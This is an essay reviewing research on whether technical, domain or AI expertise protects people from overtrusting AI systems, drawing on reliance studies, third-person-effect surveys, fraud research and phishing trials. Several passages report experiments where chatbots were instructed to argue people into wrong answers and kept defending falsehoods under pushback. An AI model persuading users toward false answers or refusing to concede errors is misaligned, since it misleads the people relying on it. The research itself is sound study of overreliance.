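# Does technical expertise protect people from overtrusting persuasive AI systems?

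## What overtrust is and which kinds of expertise might prevent it

Overtrust means trusting a machine beyond its capabilities. Researchers on automation have studied it for decades in operators of autopilots, ship navigation systems and industrial controls. Chatbots give the problem a new form because they can state a wrong answer in fluent prose, supply reasons for it and defend it when the user objects. Many people expect users who know the subject, or who know how such systems work, to catch the errors. Whether they do depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

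### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance, which is a behavior, but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot, for example, but have no time to engage it. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust led the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty to let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automated controllers and lose much of their benefit.

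*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, argues for measuring trust, an attitude, with rating scales and reliance, a behaviour, by observation. People can follow a system's advice even when they rate the system as unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a given answer, true or false. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the experimenters revealed the correct answer after each round. These participants rated the chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but on the fifth question, one they had been unsure about, they still adopted its answer 61% of the time. A survey in which experts express doubts about AI therefore does not show that they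 accept fewer of its errors.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the usual terms for behaviour. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and is measured as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Underreliance means rejecting the output when it is right, and is measured as the share of right outputs that a person rejects. Neither rate can be inferred from the other. For example, someone who rejects every output has an overreliance rate of zero and an underreliance rate of 100%.

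Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the aid fails to flag. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they held a more favourable view of AI. Neither factor has much to do with knowledge. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research that includes work in aviation, found the bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Experts could still show the bias less strongly than novices. But the review gives attention a central role, which suggests that knowledge could fail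 to protect experts who do not look closely.

Finally, calibration is the match between a person's confidence and how often that person is right. (Lee and See use the word for a related idea, the match between trust and a system's capabilities.) A well-calibrated person who feels 90% sure is right about nine times in ten. Such a person knows when to keep an answer and when to give way, so calibration bears on both kinds of reliance error.

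### What different experts know

Domain expertise is tested skill in the task itself, such as diagnosis, flying or secure programming. Its main benefit is that experts can compare the AI system's answer with their own. A doctor who has already formed a diagnosis can notice that the system's diagnosis differs and look again. Someone with no answer of their own gets no such warning. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, fits this account. Novices used the assistant mainly to learn what they did not know, while experts used it mainly as a sanity check and more often recognised and ignored its hallucinations (statements the model had made up).

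An expert's independent answer can also be wrong, and the expert may be reluctant to give it up. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations in favour of their own judgment, while novices tend to follow poor ones. Confidence may also reduce checking, because an expert who feels sure of spotting any bad answer may read quickly. When the system's error matches the expert's first guess, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

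AI expertise is professional knowledge of how AI systems are built and how they fail. An engineer who works on language models knows that they can invent references, that slightly different wording can change the answer, and that a confident tone is poor evidence of accuracy. This knowledge helps a person decide where to look for errors, but an AI specialist working outside their own field may suspect an error and still be unable to find it, because they don't know the correct drug dose or the correct reading of a contract. Specialists who have watched the systems improve may also check less than they should, or may keep looking for the failures of an earlier model.

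AI literacy is a working knowledge of AI that general users can have without being experts. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire or try to teach it in a short course. Bengio and colleagues define it roughly as the ability to use AI tools effectively and to one's benefit, and they say that how much it helps against overreliance depends heavily on context. AI literacy might lead users to verify more, but a few hours of instruction could raise their confidence faster than their skill.

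That worry rests on the difference between perceived knowledge, or how much people think they know, and tested knowledge. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) notes that many AI literacy scales rely on self-report, and that self-rated and tested knowledge often correlate weakly or not at all. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a misalignment between the two kinds of measure. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of the available instruments, accepts self-ratings as a measure of confidence or perceived change but warns against treating them as proof of proficiency, since respondents may be overconfident or underconfident. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

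The labels in this literature can mislead for the same reason. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention* calls participants "experts" if they consider themselves experts, and states that the word doesn't imply credentials. A reader who saw only the word could think the results were about skill rather than self-perception.

### Fewer errors accepted, lower score

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A novice who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. An expert corrects 12 of the 20 errors but replaces 16 of the 80 right answers with wrong ones, and so gets 64 + 12 = 76 right.

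| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs the person accepts (of 20) | 20 | 8 |
| Right outputs the person rejects (of 80) | 0 | 16 |
| Overreliance | 100% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 20% |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 80 | 76 |

The expert overrelies on the AI far less than the novice but gets a lower final score, even though the novice has no skill at all. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the expert's modest rate of rejecting right outputs loses more cases than their good rate of catching wrong ones saves.

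The same arithmetic works for any system. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *o* the person's overreliance, *u* their underreliance, and *c* the share of caught errors that they manage to correct. If each case has one right answer, the final score is

*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)*c*

while accepting everything scores *p*. Judgment pays when (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)*c* is larger than *pu*: the errors put right must outnumber the right answers thrown away. With the expert's rates the break-even point is a system that is right 75% of the time. If the system were right in only 60 cases, the expert would score 72 against the novice's 60. If it were right in 95, the expert would score 79 against 95. Real experts would presumably reject less as a system improved, but they would have to notice the improvement first. The factor *c* matters too. An expert who sees that 12 answers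 are wrong but can repair only six of them scores 70.

The expert may still be the safer person to put in charge, even with more mistakes than the novice. The score counts every mistake equally, but in many jobs some mistakes do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong output does twice the harm of rejecting a right one, the novice's 20 mistakes count as 40 and the expert's 24 count as 32. Whether expertise protects people therefore depends on which error they need to avoid and how much harm each error does.

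### What a test of protection needs

To show that expertise protects people from overtrust, a study must include some wrong AI output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some research measures only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and not over- or underreliance. If the AI is usually right, a person who accepts all of its errors can still get a high joint score.

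It also needs a less expert group doing the same task with the same outputs. If doctors accept 40% of an AI system's errors, that figure alone doesn't show whether medical training helped, because medical students or members of the public might also accept 40%, or 90%. Few studies make this comparison. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the 22 listed this as a limitation.

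The remaining requirement is a baseline without AI. The expert in the example scored 76 with the system, which would be an improvement if the same expert scored 70 alone but a decline if the expert scored 78. A baseline also identifies people who would have made the same mistake unaided, whom the simple definition counts as overreliant even though the AI system changed nothing. Most recent experiments therefore record a first answer, show the AI output and then let the person revise. Researchers can then calculate two stricter rates from the cases where the person and the system disagree: how often people who started wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started right kept their answer despite wrong advice. But this procedure makes everyone think before they see the advice, which people at work may not do, so it could understate overreliance in practice.

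In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who started wrong accepted right advice in 64.3% of cases. Those who started right resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of cases and gave up their correct answer in the remaining third or so. The study included wrong outputs and a baseline, but all the participants practised dermatology, so the results don't show whether people without that training would have accepted wrong advice more often.

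### From advice to persuasion

Plain advice is an answer, perhaps with a confidence score, which the person can weigh only against their own view and the adviser's record. A persuasive system also gives reasons and answers objections. In principle this could help experts, since they can check the premises of a bad argument. It could also mislead them if a plausible argument displaces the answer they would have reached on their own.

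In an experiment with 420 undergraduates, Jones and colleagues compared an AI system that only displayed its answer as a message with one that could hold a conversation. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI system supported a wrong answer. 17% of students switched to that answer when they saw only the message, and 42% switched when the system could converse with them. In earlier rounds without feedback, the chatbot won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Bare messages produced no such gap, so students did respond to the quality of the arguments, but not enough to reliably reject false ones.

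Across the four experiments, participants who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability higher were somewhat more accurate but not detectably more resistant to persuasion. Those who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoy effortful thinking did tend to resist more. These results are weak evidence about professionals because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", nobody earned money for being right, and the chatbot was instructed to persuade, which is not how most AI errors come about. Confidence helped people whose first answer was correct, but it was a poor sign of correctness, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence on these deliberately tricky questions were wrong.

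Cited sources can persuade people, just as arguments can. When the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study judged that none of the citations supported a wrong AI answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one citation supported it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the dermatologists rated the citations themselves, so doubts about the AI's answer may have affected the ratings. Still, we would want experts to read the evidence, and the dermatologists who did so often made the wrong decision.

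Most of the experiments on expertise tested models older than the leading ones of late 2026. Jones and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, since withdrawn, and GPT-5. Newer models make fewer errors. Those that remain may be harder to catch, because they are subtler or because people stop looking for them, or easier, if a rare mistake stands out against a good record. A difference between the two OpenAI models suggests that errors are becoming harder to catch. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up a false position when a participant pushed back, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most.

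## Surveys of people who think others are easier to influence

The third-person effect is the belief that a message or technology influences other people more than oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in his 1983 paper *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. Experts who hold this belief about AI systems may check answers less carefully than they should, because they expect the errors to mislead only other people. They may be right that they are harder to mislead, since expertise probably makes some errors easier to catch. Researchers can use a survey to record the belief, but they have to observe what people do to find out whether it is true.

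### Measuring the effect

Davison hypothesized that people exposed to a persuasive message expect it to affect others more than themselves, and that this expectation can lead them to act. He connected the effect with censorship, in which the censor never admits to being influenced and acts to protect people with "impressionable minds".

Monck's *The Third Person Effect* quotes one of Davison's examples, which comes from two American surveys in 1945. Nearly four out of five respondents said that the Nazi mass killings of Jews had not changed their own attitudes towards Jews in the United States. In one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change. Respondents may have exaggerated the effect on others, but Davison also asked whether people underestimate the effect on themselves, which would be the more worrying mistake in someone who uses an AI system.

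Davison's paper set off decades of research, which *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* (2023) reviews. Researchers usually ask people to rate a message's influence on themselves and on others, and then subtract:

third-person gap = rated influence on others − rated influence on self

A positive gap is called a third-person effect, and a negative gap is called a first-person effect. First-person effects tend to appear when people would like to be influenced, such as by good advice.

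Education does not seem to close the gap between how much people think the media influences them and how much they think it influences others. *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* reports surveys of two Midwestern cities in which almost 90% of respondents judged that the mass media influenced them less than it influenced other people. The gap was wider among respondents with more education, mostly because they rated the influence on others higher without a matching rise in their ratings of the influence on themselves.

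People also seem to judge effects on others differently from effects on themselves. In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found that people estimated effects on others by a simple rule, that more exposure means more influence, but considered more conditions when estimating effects on themselves. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day might think that colleagues who do the same must absorb many of its errors, yet consider their own use harmless because they know what to look for.

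Subtracting people's ratings of the influence on themselves from their ratings of the influence on others also hides how high both ratings are. On a seven-point scale, a person who answers 1 for themselves and 3 for others has a gap of 2, and so does a person who answers 5 and 7. But the second person expects to be influenced a good deal, and so has a reason to check what they are told.

### ChatGPT and AI-generated misinformation

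Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed a national sample of 1,004 people in the United States about ChatGPT. Respondents thought they were more capable than others of using it critically, ethically and efficiently. The gap between how they rated themselves and others correlated with how much they thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not with how much they knew when tested.

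We would expect this result if the sense of superiority came from confidence rather than competence, but it does not prove that. Some respondents with a large gap could have been able to use ChatGPT critically, a skill that a test of facts about it would miss. For example, a lawyer who has no idea how the model works may still notice that it has invented a court case. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who feel capable with a tool may conclude that they must know a lot about it. The survey also did not test whether respondents accepted wrong output, so it did not measure how often anyone relied on ChatGPT too much.

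Chung and colleagues' question about influence concerned ChatGPT's benefits, and respondents expected to benefit more than other people (a first-person effect). So the survey does not show that Americans think ChatGPT misleads others more than themselves, although the ratings of critical use come close to showing this.

The more capable respondents thought they were relative to others, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT and the more they supported programmes to teach people about it. Davison's censor, by contrast, restricts a message because he thinks others cannot handle it. Perhaps people who are confident in their own ability see regulation mainly as a nuisance to themselves and think teaching is for everyone else.

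In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation. Respondents were more modest than those in Chung and colleagues' study, recognising that such misinformation easily influenced them too. Those who perceived stronger effects, on themselves or on others, were more likely to favour corrective action but no more likely to favour restrictive action. The subject of the questions may explain much of the contrast between the two studies, since people choose to use ChatGPT and can take pride in using it well, whereas misinformation reaches them unasked and often without a label.

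In *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study of three countries, participants acknowledged that AI-generated content could mislead them but still saw others as more vulnerable. They said that they had become more careful, and that this care was fragile and demanding. For overtrust, the acknowledgement probably matters more than the comparison, because people who expect that AI-generated content will sometimes mislead them have a reason to check it, however vulnerable they think others are.

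Chen and Chiu (2026) considered AI literacy in an experiment in Taiwan, reported in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*. They recruited 497 people through university courses, social media advertisements and community organisations. Each participant read a false health message in the style of the messaging app LINE. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote some of the messages, including details such as an invented Harvard report, and the researchers adapted the others from hoaxes already in circulation. Participants then rated the message's influence on themselves and on the general public.

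People who rated their own AI literacy higher saw a larger gap between themselves and the public. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated literacy went with a rise of 0.22 standard deviations in the gap, after controlling for the other traits measured. The standardized coefficients were similar for confidence in one's ability to verify information (0.24) and for a questionnaire score for critical thinking (0.18). The coefficient for mental effort was negative (−0.30), so participants who found the message harder to judge saw a smaller gap. Chen and Chiu suggest that even capable people realize they are vulnerable too when they struggle to judge a message. If so, the gap could shrink among AI-literate people as AI-written text becomes harder to judge.

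Participants correctly identified whether a message came from AI or a human 53.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't by itself show that the self-rated experts were wrong about their ability, because the low score partly reflects the choice of messages. The researchers had aimed for ones that people would identify at about the rate of chance. Participants were also asked who wrote the messages, not whether they believed them. All the messages were false, and a reader could wrongly attribute one to a human without believing it.

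In the second stage of the experiment, Chen and Chiu gave 378 people either an unrelated text or one of three short courses, each with about seven minutes of practice. One course explained how AI systems work and why they make things up, another taught fact-checking, and the third taught people to recognise manipulation such as false urgency. All three reduced the gap relative to the unrelated text, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points on the seven-point scale. People who had just studied AI therefore felt less superior, although those who already considered themselves AI-literate felt more so. The practice may explain the difference, because it let participants discover how hard the task was.

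The course on how AI works did less for accuracy than the other courses. Participants who had learned about manipulation were 11.6 percentage points more accurate than those who had learned about AI, and 6.8 points more accurate than those who had learned fact-checking. This is odd because the human-written hoaxes used the same kinds of manipulation, so recognising it should not reveal who wrote a message. We would not put much weight on the ranking until someone repeats the study with a test of whether people believe the claims.

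### What a gap can prove

Most people in a group can be right that they are influenced less than average. Suppose ten people read a misleading AI answer, and nine of them move 1 point towards it on an opinion scale while one moves 11 points. The average shift is 2 points, so the nine are right to say that the answer influenced them less than average. The figure of almost 90% from the Midwestern surveys could therefore, in principle, arise without anyone being mistaken.

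The average gap is more informative. If all ten people rated everything accurately, each of the nine who moved 1 point would report an influence of 1 on themselves and 19/9, or about 2.1, on the average other person, a gap of about 1.1. The person who moved 11 points would report 11 and 1, a gap of −10. The ten gaps add up to zero, as they would for any other set of shifts. So if the average gap in a representative sample is positive, some members have made a mistake or used the scale differently for themselves and for others.

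The calculation can't identify which respondents are mistaken. A security engineer and a novice may report the same gap, and the engineer may be right. The calculation also fails when the sample differs from the "others" in the question. A group of engineers could be less easily influenced than the general public, and their average gap should then be positive. Chen and Chiu's volunteers were not a representative sample either.

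In *Fears about AI-mediated communication*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 765 Americans about AI tools that alter a person's text, voice or appearance on video. Each participant was asked about either their own use or other people's, so nobody compared the two directly. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their own likelihood of using the tools at 40 on average and other people's at 71. This gap is hard to explain unless participants overestimated other people's use, as Purcell and colleagues conclude, or understated their own. Participants also expected their own use to follow their view of what is acceptable more closely than other people's use would. The ratings concern using AI rather than being influenced by it, but they show that the gap can appear even when nobody is asked both questions.

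To measure influence itself, researchers have to compare what people conclude after reading a message with what they, or similar people, conclude without it. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments that made this comparison, with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether they believed a human or an AI system had written it. Warning participants beforehand about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A survey taken after the warning would have shown more scepticism, even though the article still misled people.

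### Ability and the bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is closely related to the third-person effect. People rate themselves as less prone than others to common errors of judgment, such as favouring evidence for what they already believe. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that intelligence did not reduce this tendency. Their participants read descriptions of several biases, rated their own susceptibility and an average person's, and did tasks that measured some of the same biases.

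Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) summarize the results in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. Participants with higher self-reported scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, had larger blind spots. So did those who did better on problems with a tempting wrong answer, and those who said they enjoyed thinking hard. But the size of a person's blind spot, meaning how much less biased they thought they were than others, was generally unrelated to how biased they were on the tasks.

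An article in The New Yorker took the study to mean that smart people are more biased. A comment on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that West and colleagues noted that most cognitive biases are weaker in people of higher ability. A clever person who claims to be less biased than average may therefore be right about many biases, but the study suggests that such claims are a poor guide to who is actually less biased.

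Other studies have not consistently found that people with higher ability have a larger blind spot. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Scopelliti and others in which the size of the blind spot was unrelated to verbal SAT scores and had a small negative correlation with mathematics scores. That study covered mostly social biases, such as stereotyping, whereas West and colleagues studied errors of reasoning. Both used self-reported SAT scores, which people may misremember or inflate.

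Mandel and colleagues also question whether the blind spot is a failure of self-knowledge. The usual questionnaire begins by describing a bias as something that people in general show. Participants can reasonably apply this to "the average survey respondent", but it gives them no information about themselves. If participants reason this way, ratings of others should cluster in the upper half of the scale and ratings of oneself should vary more. Both predictions held in their first experiment, with 653 Canadians and Americans. About 74% of participants rated the average respondent above the midpoint, and about 50% rated themselves above it. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.73 for others and 4.20 for oneself, a fairly modest difference.

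The same problem could affect surveys about AI. The phrase "AI-generated misinformation" in a questionnaire already implies that the content misleads people, and respondents may simply repeat this when they rate its effect on the public. Such cues could explain some of the gap that Chen and Chiu measured, but they would not so easily explain why the gap was larger among people who thought highly of their own AI literacy.

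### Claiming to know things that do not exist

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir and colleagues (2015) measured unjustified confidence without asking people to compare themselves with others. They asked participants how well they knew a list of financial terms, including some the researchers had invented, so any claim to know those was mistaken. Participants who rated their own financial knowledge higher claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, independently of how much they actually knew about finance.

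The effect was specific to the topic. People who thought they knew a lot about biology, for example, overclaimed about biology in particular, which counts against the idea that some people rate their knowledge highly on every topic. The relationship remained when participants were warned that some items were fictitious, so a wish to impress the researchers probably doesn't explain it either.

The strongest evidence in the part of the abstract that Bownds (2015) reproduces in *Overclaiming* comes from an experiment in which some participants took an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. The easy quiz made people feel more expert and more likely to say that they knew places that do not exist. They had learned nothing that could justify this, so feeling like an expert was enough to produce the mistake.

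The experiment has a parallel in the use of AI systems, which sometimes invent terms, references and product features. A user who feels expert may find an invented item vaguely familiar and read on, while someone who has never heard of it might look it up. Atir and colleagues did not test this, and claiming to recognise a word is a smaller step than acting on a wrong answer. Their results show that, among people with the same actual knowledge, those who feel more expert are more likely to claim to recognise something that doesn't exist. This does not mean that real experts overclaim more than novices.

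### Showing people that they can be fooled

An unjustified sense of resistance may make people easier to mislead. Sagarin and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, used advertisements to test whether removing it helps. They taught students to distinguish advertisements that quote a real authority on the product from those that use a fake one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. After the training, students found the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. In the terms used for AI advice, general suspicion would have replaced overreliance with underreliance. In a further experiment, the resistance lasted beyond the training session and appeared outside the laboratory.

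In the last experiment, some students judged a deceptive advertisement and then learned that, if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. These students showed the strongest resistance to later deceptive advertisements. Telling students that they were vulnerable was less effective, presumably because people can easily agree that advertising fools people while making an exception for themselves. Coutinho and Sagarin (2007), in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, later applied the approach to advertisements that falsely present a product as scarce.

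The students' ratings of advertisements are closer to behaviour than a general opinion about one's own resistance, but they don't show what the students would do with money at stake. The students had also just learned to recognise the one kind of trick they faced. An AI system's errors share no feature that people can learn to recognise in this way, so showing people that a chatbot has fooled them once may teach them to check more often but not what to look for.

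## Fraud victims who knew the subject

Fraud is a harsher test of resistance than rating advertisements, because the people who fail it lose money. Two reports, one American and one British, concluded that some victims knew more than average about the subject of the fraud, even though we might expect someone who understands investments, for example, to be hard to cheat with a bogus one.

### What the victims knew

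The NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) looked at fraud against older Americans. (NASD was then the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers.) Researchers telephoned 165 people who were confirmed to have lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud. They also telephoned 150 randomly selected people over 45, who served as the non-victims. Everyone answered eight questions about finance, such as whether mutual funds pay a guaranteed return (they do not) and what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise (they fall).

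| Correct answers | All eight questions | Mutual fund returns | Bond prices | Diversification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud victims | 58% | 73% | 54% | 34% |
| Non-victims, likely active investors | 48% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
| All non-victims | 41% | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Lottery fraud victims | 32% | 31% | 6% | 10% |

The researchers had expected the investment victims to know less than the non-victims, but the victims scored almost 17 points higher. (One passage in the report puts the gap at almost 27 points, which the report's own table contradicts.) This may be because many of the non-victims had never invested. To check, the researchers selected 73 "likely active investors" who met at least two of five conditions, such as having a degree, earning over $75,000 or consulting a stockbroker. The victims still scored 9 points higher, although this difference just missed the usual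 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The check was also rough, since a well-paid graduate counted as a likely active investor even without owning any shares.

Most of the victims' lead over the active investors came from three questions about mutual funds and bonds. They did no better on compound interest, and slightly worse on whether spreading money across investments lowers risk. The victims took the survey only after the fraud, so they may have learned about these products from the fraudulent pitches, or read up on them after losing their money.

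The British evidence is thinner. *The psychology of scams* (2009), written by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, then a UK consumer protection agency, states in its summary that victims often have better than average background knowledge of the scam's subject and that this can increase their risk. The claim rests mainly on interviews with 25 people who had lost money. One had dealt with London stockbrokers and assumed that the fraudsters were no different. Another had worked in the fuel industry for years and did not doubt an alternative fuel offer. The researchers did not test what the interviewees knew or compare them with people who had turned down similar offers. They cite a 2007 study by Shadel and Schweitzer-Pak as confirmation, but Doug Shadel also worked on the NASD study, so the two reports are less independent than they look.

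### Overconfidence, effort and exposure

The Exeter psychologists' main explanation is overconfidence. People who know a lot about an area feel competent in it, and once they lean towards accepting an offer, they look for information that supports accepting it. The NASD survey fits this explanation, because investment victims were more likely than the active investors to say they relied on their own experience and knowledge. Fraudsters can also exploit a victim's reputation for expertise through what the NASD researchers call the "expert snare", in which the caller praises the victim's knowledge, making it embarrassing to ask a basic question. People who believe that scams work mainly on others (the third-person effect) have even less reason to ask one.

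Victims don't seem to be careless readers. In two questionnaire surveys by the Exeter team, victims and people who had nearly become victims reported putting more thought into the offer than non-victims, who often threw it away almost unread. The surveys included only about 35 victims and near-victims in total, and their interest in the offer may have led them to think more about it, rather than the extra thought leading to the loss.

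Victims' checks can also fail when the fraudsters supply the evidence. One interviewee recalled that the sellers had suggested looking at their website. It looked genuine and matched what they had said, which the interviewee took as confirmation. The Exeter team therefore doubted that telling people to read offers more carefully would help, and preferred to teach them to recognise a scam at a glance.

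Knowledgeable people may also receive more fraudulent offers. The NASD study's investment victims were more likely than other people to read material from unknown sales agents and to attend free investment seminars. *The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure (via email)* used a survey of 6,207 people in Spain and separated receiving scam emails from becoming a victim of fraud. People with more financial knowledge, whether tested or self-rated, reported more scam emails, but their knowledge did not protect them from becoming victims. People who held more financial products were more exposed and more often victims. However, people have to recognise a scam email to report it, so those who know more may notice more of them rather than receive more.

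### Why known victims are a misleading sample

Greater exposure to fraudulent offers could produce the NASD result even if knowledge protects people. If 1,000 active investors each receive ten fraudulent offers and accept 1% of them, they accept 100 in total. If 1,000 other people each receive two and accept 3%, they accept 60. A researcher who interviewed the victims would find mostly investors and might conclude that knowing about investments is dangerous, even though the investors were a third as likely to accept any given offer.

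To learn whether knowledge protects people from fraud, we need to know what share of the knowledgeable people who received an offer became victims, not just how many victims were knowledgeable. We can't calculate that share from the NASD study because its victims came from non-random lists. The victims and non-victims also differed in other ways. 69% of the investment victims had a college degree, compared with 37% of the non-victims, and 50% of the investment victims approached refused to take part, compared with 78% of the non-victims. Only 20% to 60% of confirmed victims admitted to having been defrauded, depending on the wording of the question, so the non-victim group may have included victims who did not say so.

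Some studies, however, have linked financial knowledge to better fraud detection. In *Financial literacy and fraud detection*, Engels, Kumar and Philip (2020) found that people whose financial knowledge was one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to detect fraud. They used a survey that asked 5,698 Americans whether anyone had used or tried to use one of their accounts without permission in the past five years. About a quarter said yes.

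Engels and colleagues count a yes as detection because they assume that fraudsters target everyone about equally. Without that assumption, a yes could just as well mean that the person had suffered more fraud. In the survey, 15% of people who used none of the eight common financial products said yes, compared with 57% of those who used all eight. The link with knowledge appeared among both light and heavy users of these products, which makes exposure a less likely explanation. But the result is weak evidence about resistance to persuasion, because a thief can use a stolen card number without persuading the owner of anything.

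Two earlier studies that Engels and colleagues cite are more relevant, because they look at how people respond to an offer in front of them. In the first, an experiment, people who understood financial markets better were better at identifying fraudulent advertisements. In the second, young people with more financial knowledge were more likely to decline a fraudulent investment scheme. Wei, Peng and Wu (2021), in *Financial literacy and fraud detection*, also found that detection rose with financial literacy in China. In 2019 FINRA, NASD's successor, reported that people with low financial literacy were more likely to lose money to a fraudster. FINRA was trying to learn why some targets of scams don't become victims, which is much closer to the right comparison.

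The research is mixed and does not settle whether knowledge protects people from fraud. The Spanish paper's review lists studies in which victims knew more than non-victims, studies in which they knew less, and studies that found no difference. Several found more fraud among people who overestimated their financial knowledge, but the Spanish survey did not. Knowledge probably makes people somewhat less likely to accept a given fraudulent offer, but the benefit may be small enough for greater exposure to fraudulent offers to cancel it.

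### Technical people and phishing

In phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted sender to steal a password or install malicious software. In March 2025 a phishing email fooled Troy Hunt, even though he is a security specialist who runs Have I Been Pwned, a site that tells people when their data has leaked. He published an account of it, *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, about half an hour later.

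Hunt was in London and badly jet-lagged when the email convinced him that he could no longer send his newsletter through the mailing service Mailchimp. He followed the link to a fake site and entered his password and a one-time code. An automated system passed both to the real site and exported about 16,000 subscriber records within minutes. The day before, Hunt had spent a couple of hours with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discussing how to promote passkeys, a login method that does not work on a fake site.

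Hunt should have stopped when his password manager, which fills in his details on sites it recognises, left the login form blank. He carried on because he knew from experience that companies often use one web address for registration and another for logging in, which gave him an innocent explanation for the blank form. Still, he had recognised many similar emails before, and he blamed this failure largely on tiredness. His case shows that an expert can be caught, but not how often that happens.

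*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health received simulated phishing emails over eight months. The hospital system's staff include doctors, nurses, administrators and IT workers. The researchers measured how often employees clicked the links in the emails. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error page with no advice.

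On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. A false notice about Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, and one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. How recently they had taken the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference to their click rate. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful.

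Ho and colleagues randomised who received brief training, so their result does not measure the effect of technical skill. An earlier experiment by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), is slightly more relevant to skill. They sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of a company over 15 months. Training people after they clicked did not make them more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. According to a summary in *A Serious Game for Simulating Cyberattacks to Teach Cybersecurity* (2023), the most vulnerable employees used computers every day, but only for repetitive tasks in specialised software. So daily computer use is not enough to protect people, though a broader understanding of computers might be.

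*Sustaining Cyber Awareness (2025)* is more favourable to training, reporting that repeated simulations with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. However, Ho and colleagues found that many more people fall for some emails than others, which makes a fall over time hard to interpret. The same study also found that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during periods of recruitment but about 25% of successful phishing attempts involved them, which implies a rate roughly three times that of their colleagues. New employees don't yet know what a normal request looks like in their workplace, and a general security course cannot teach them this kind of subject knowledge.

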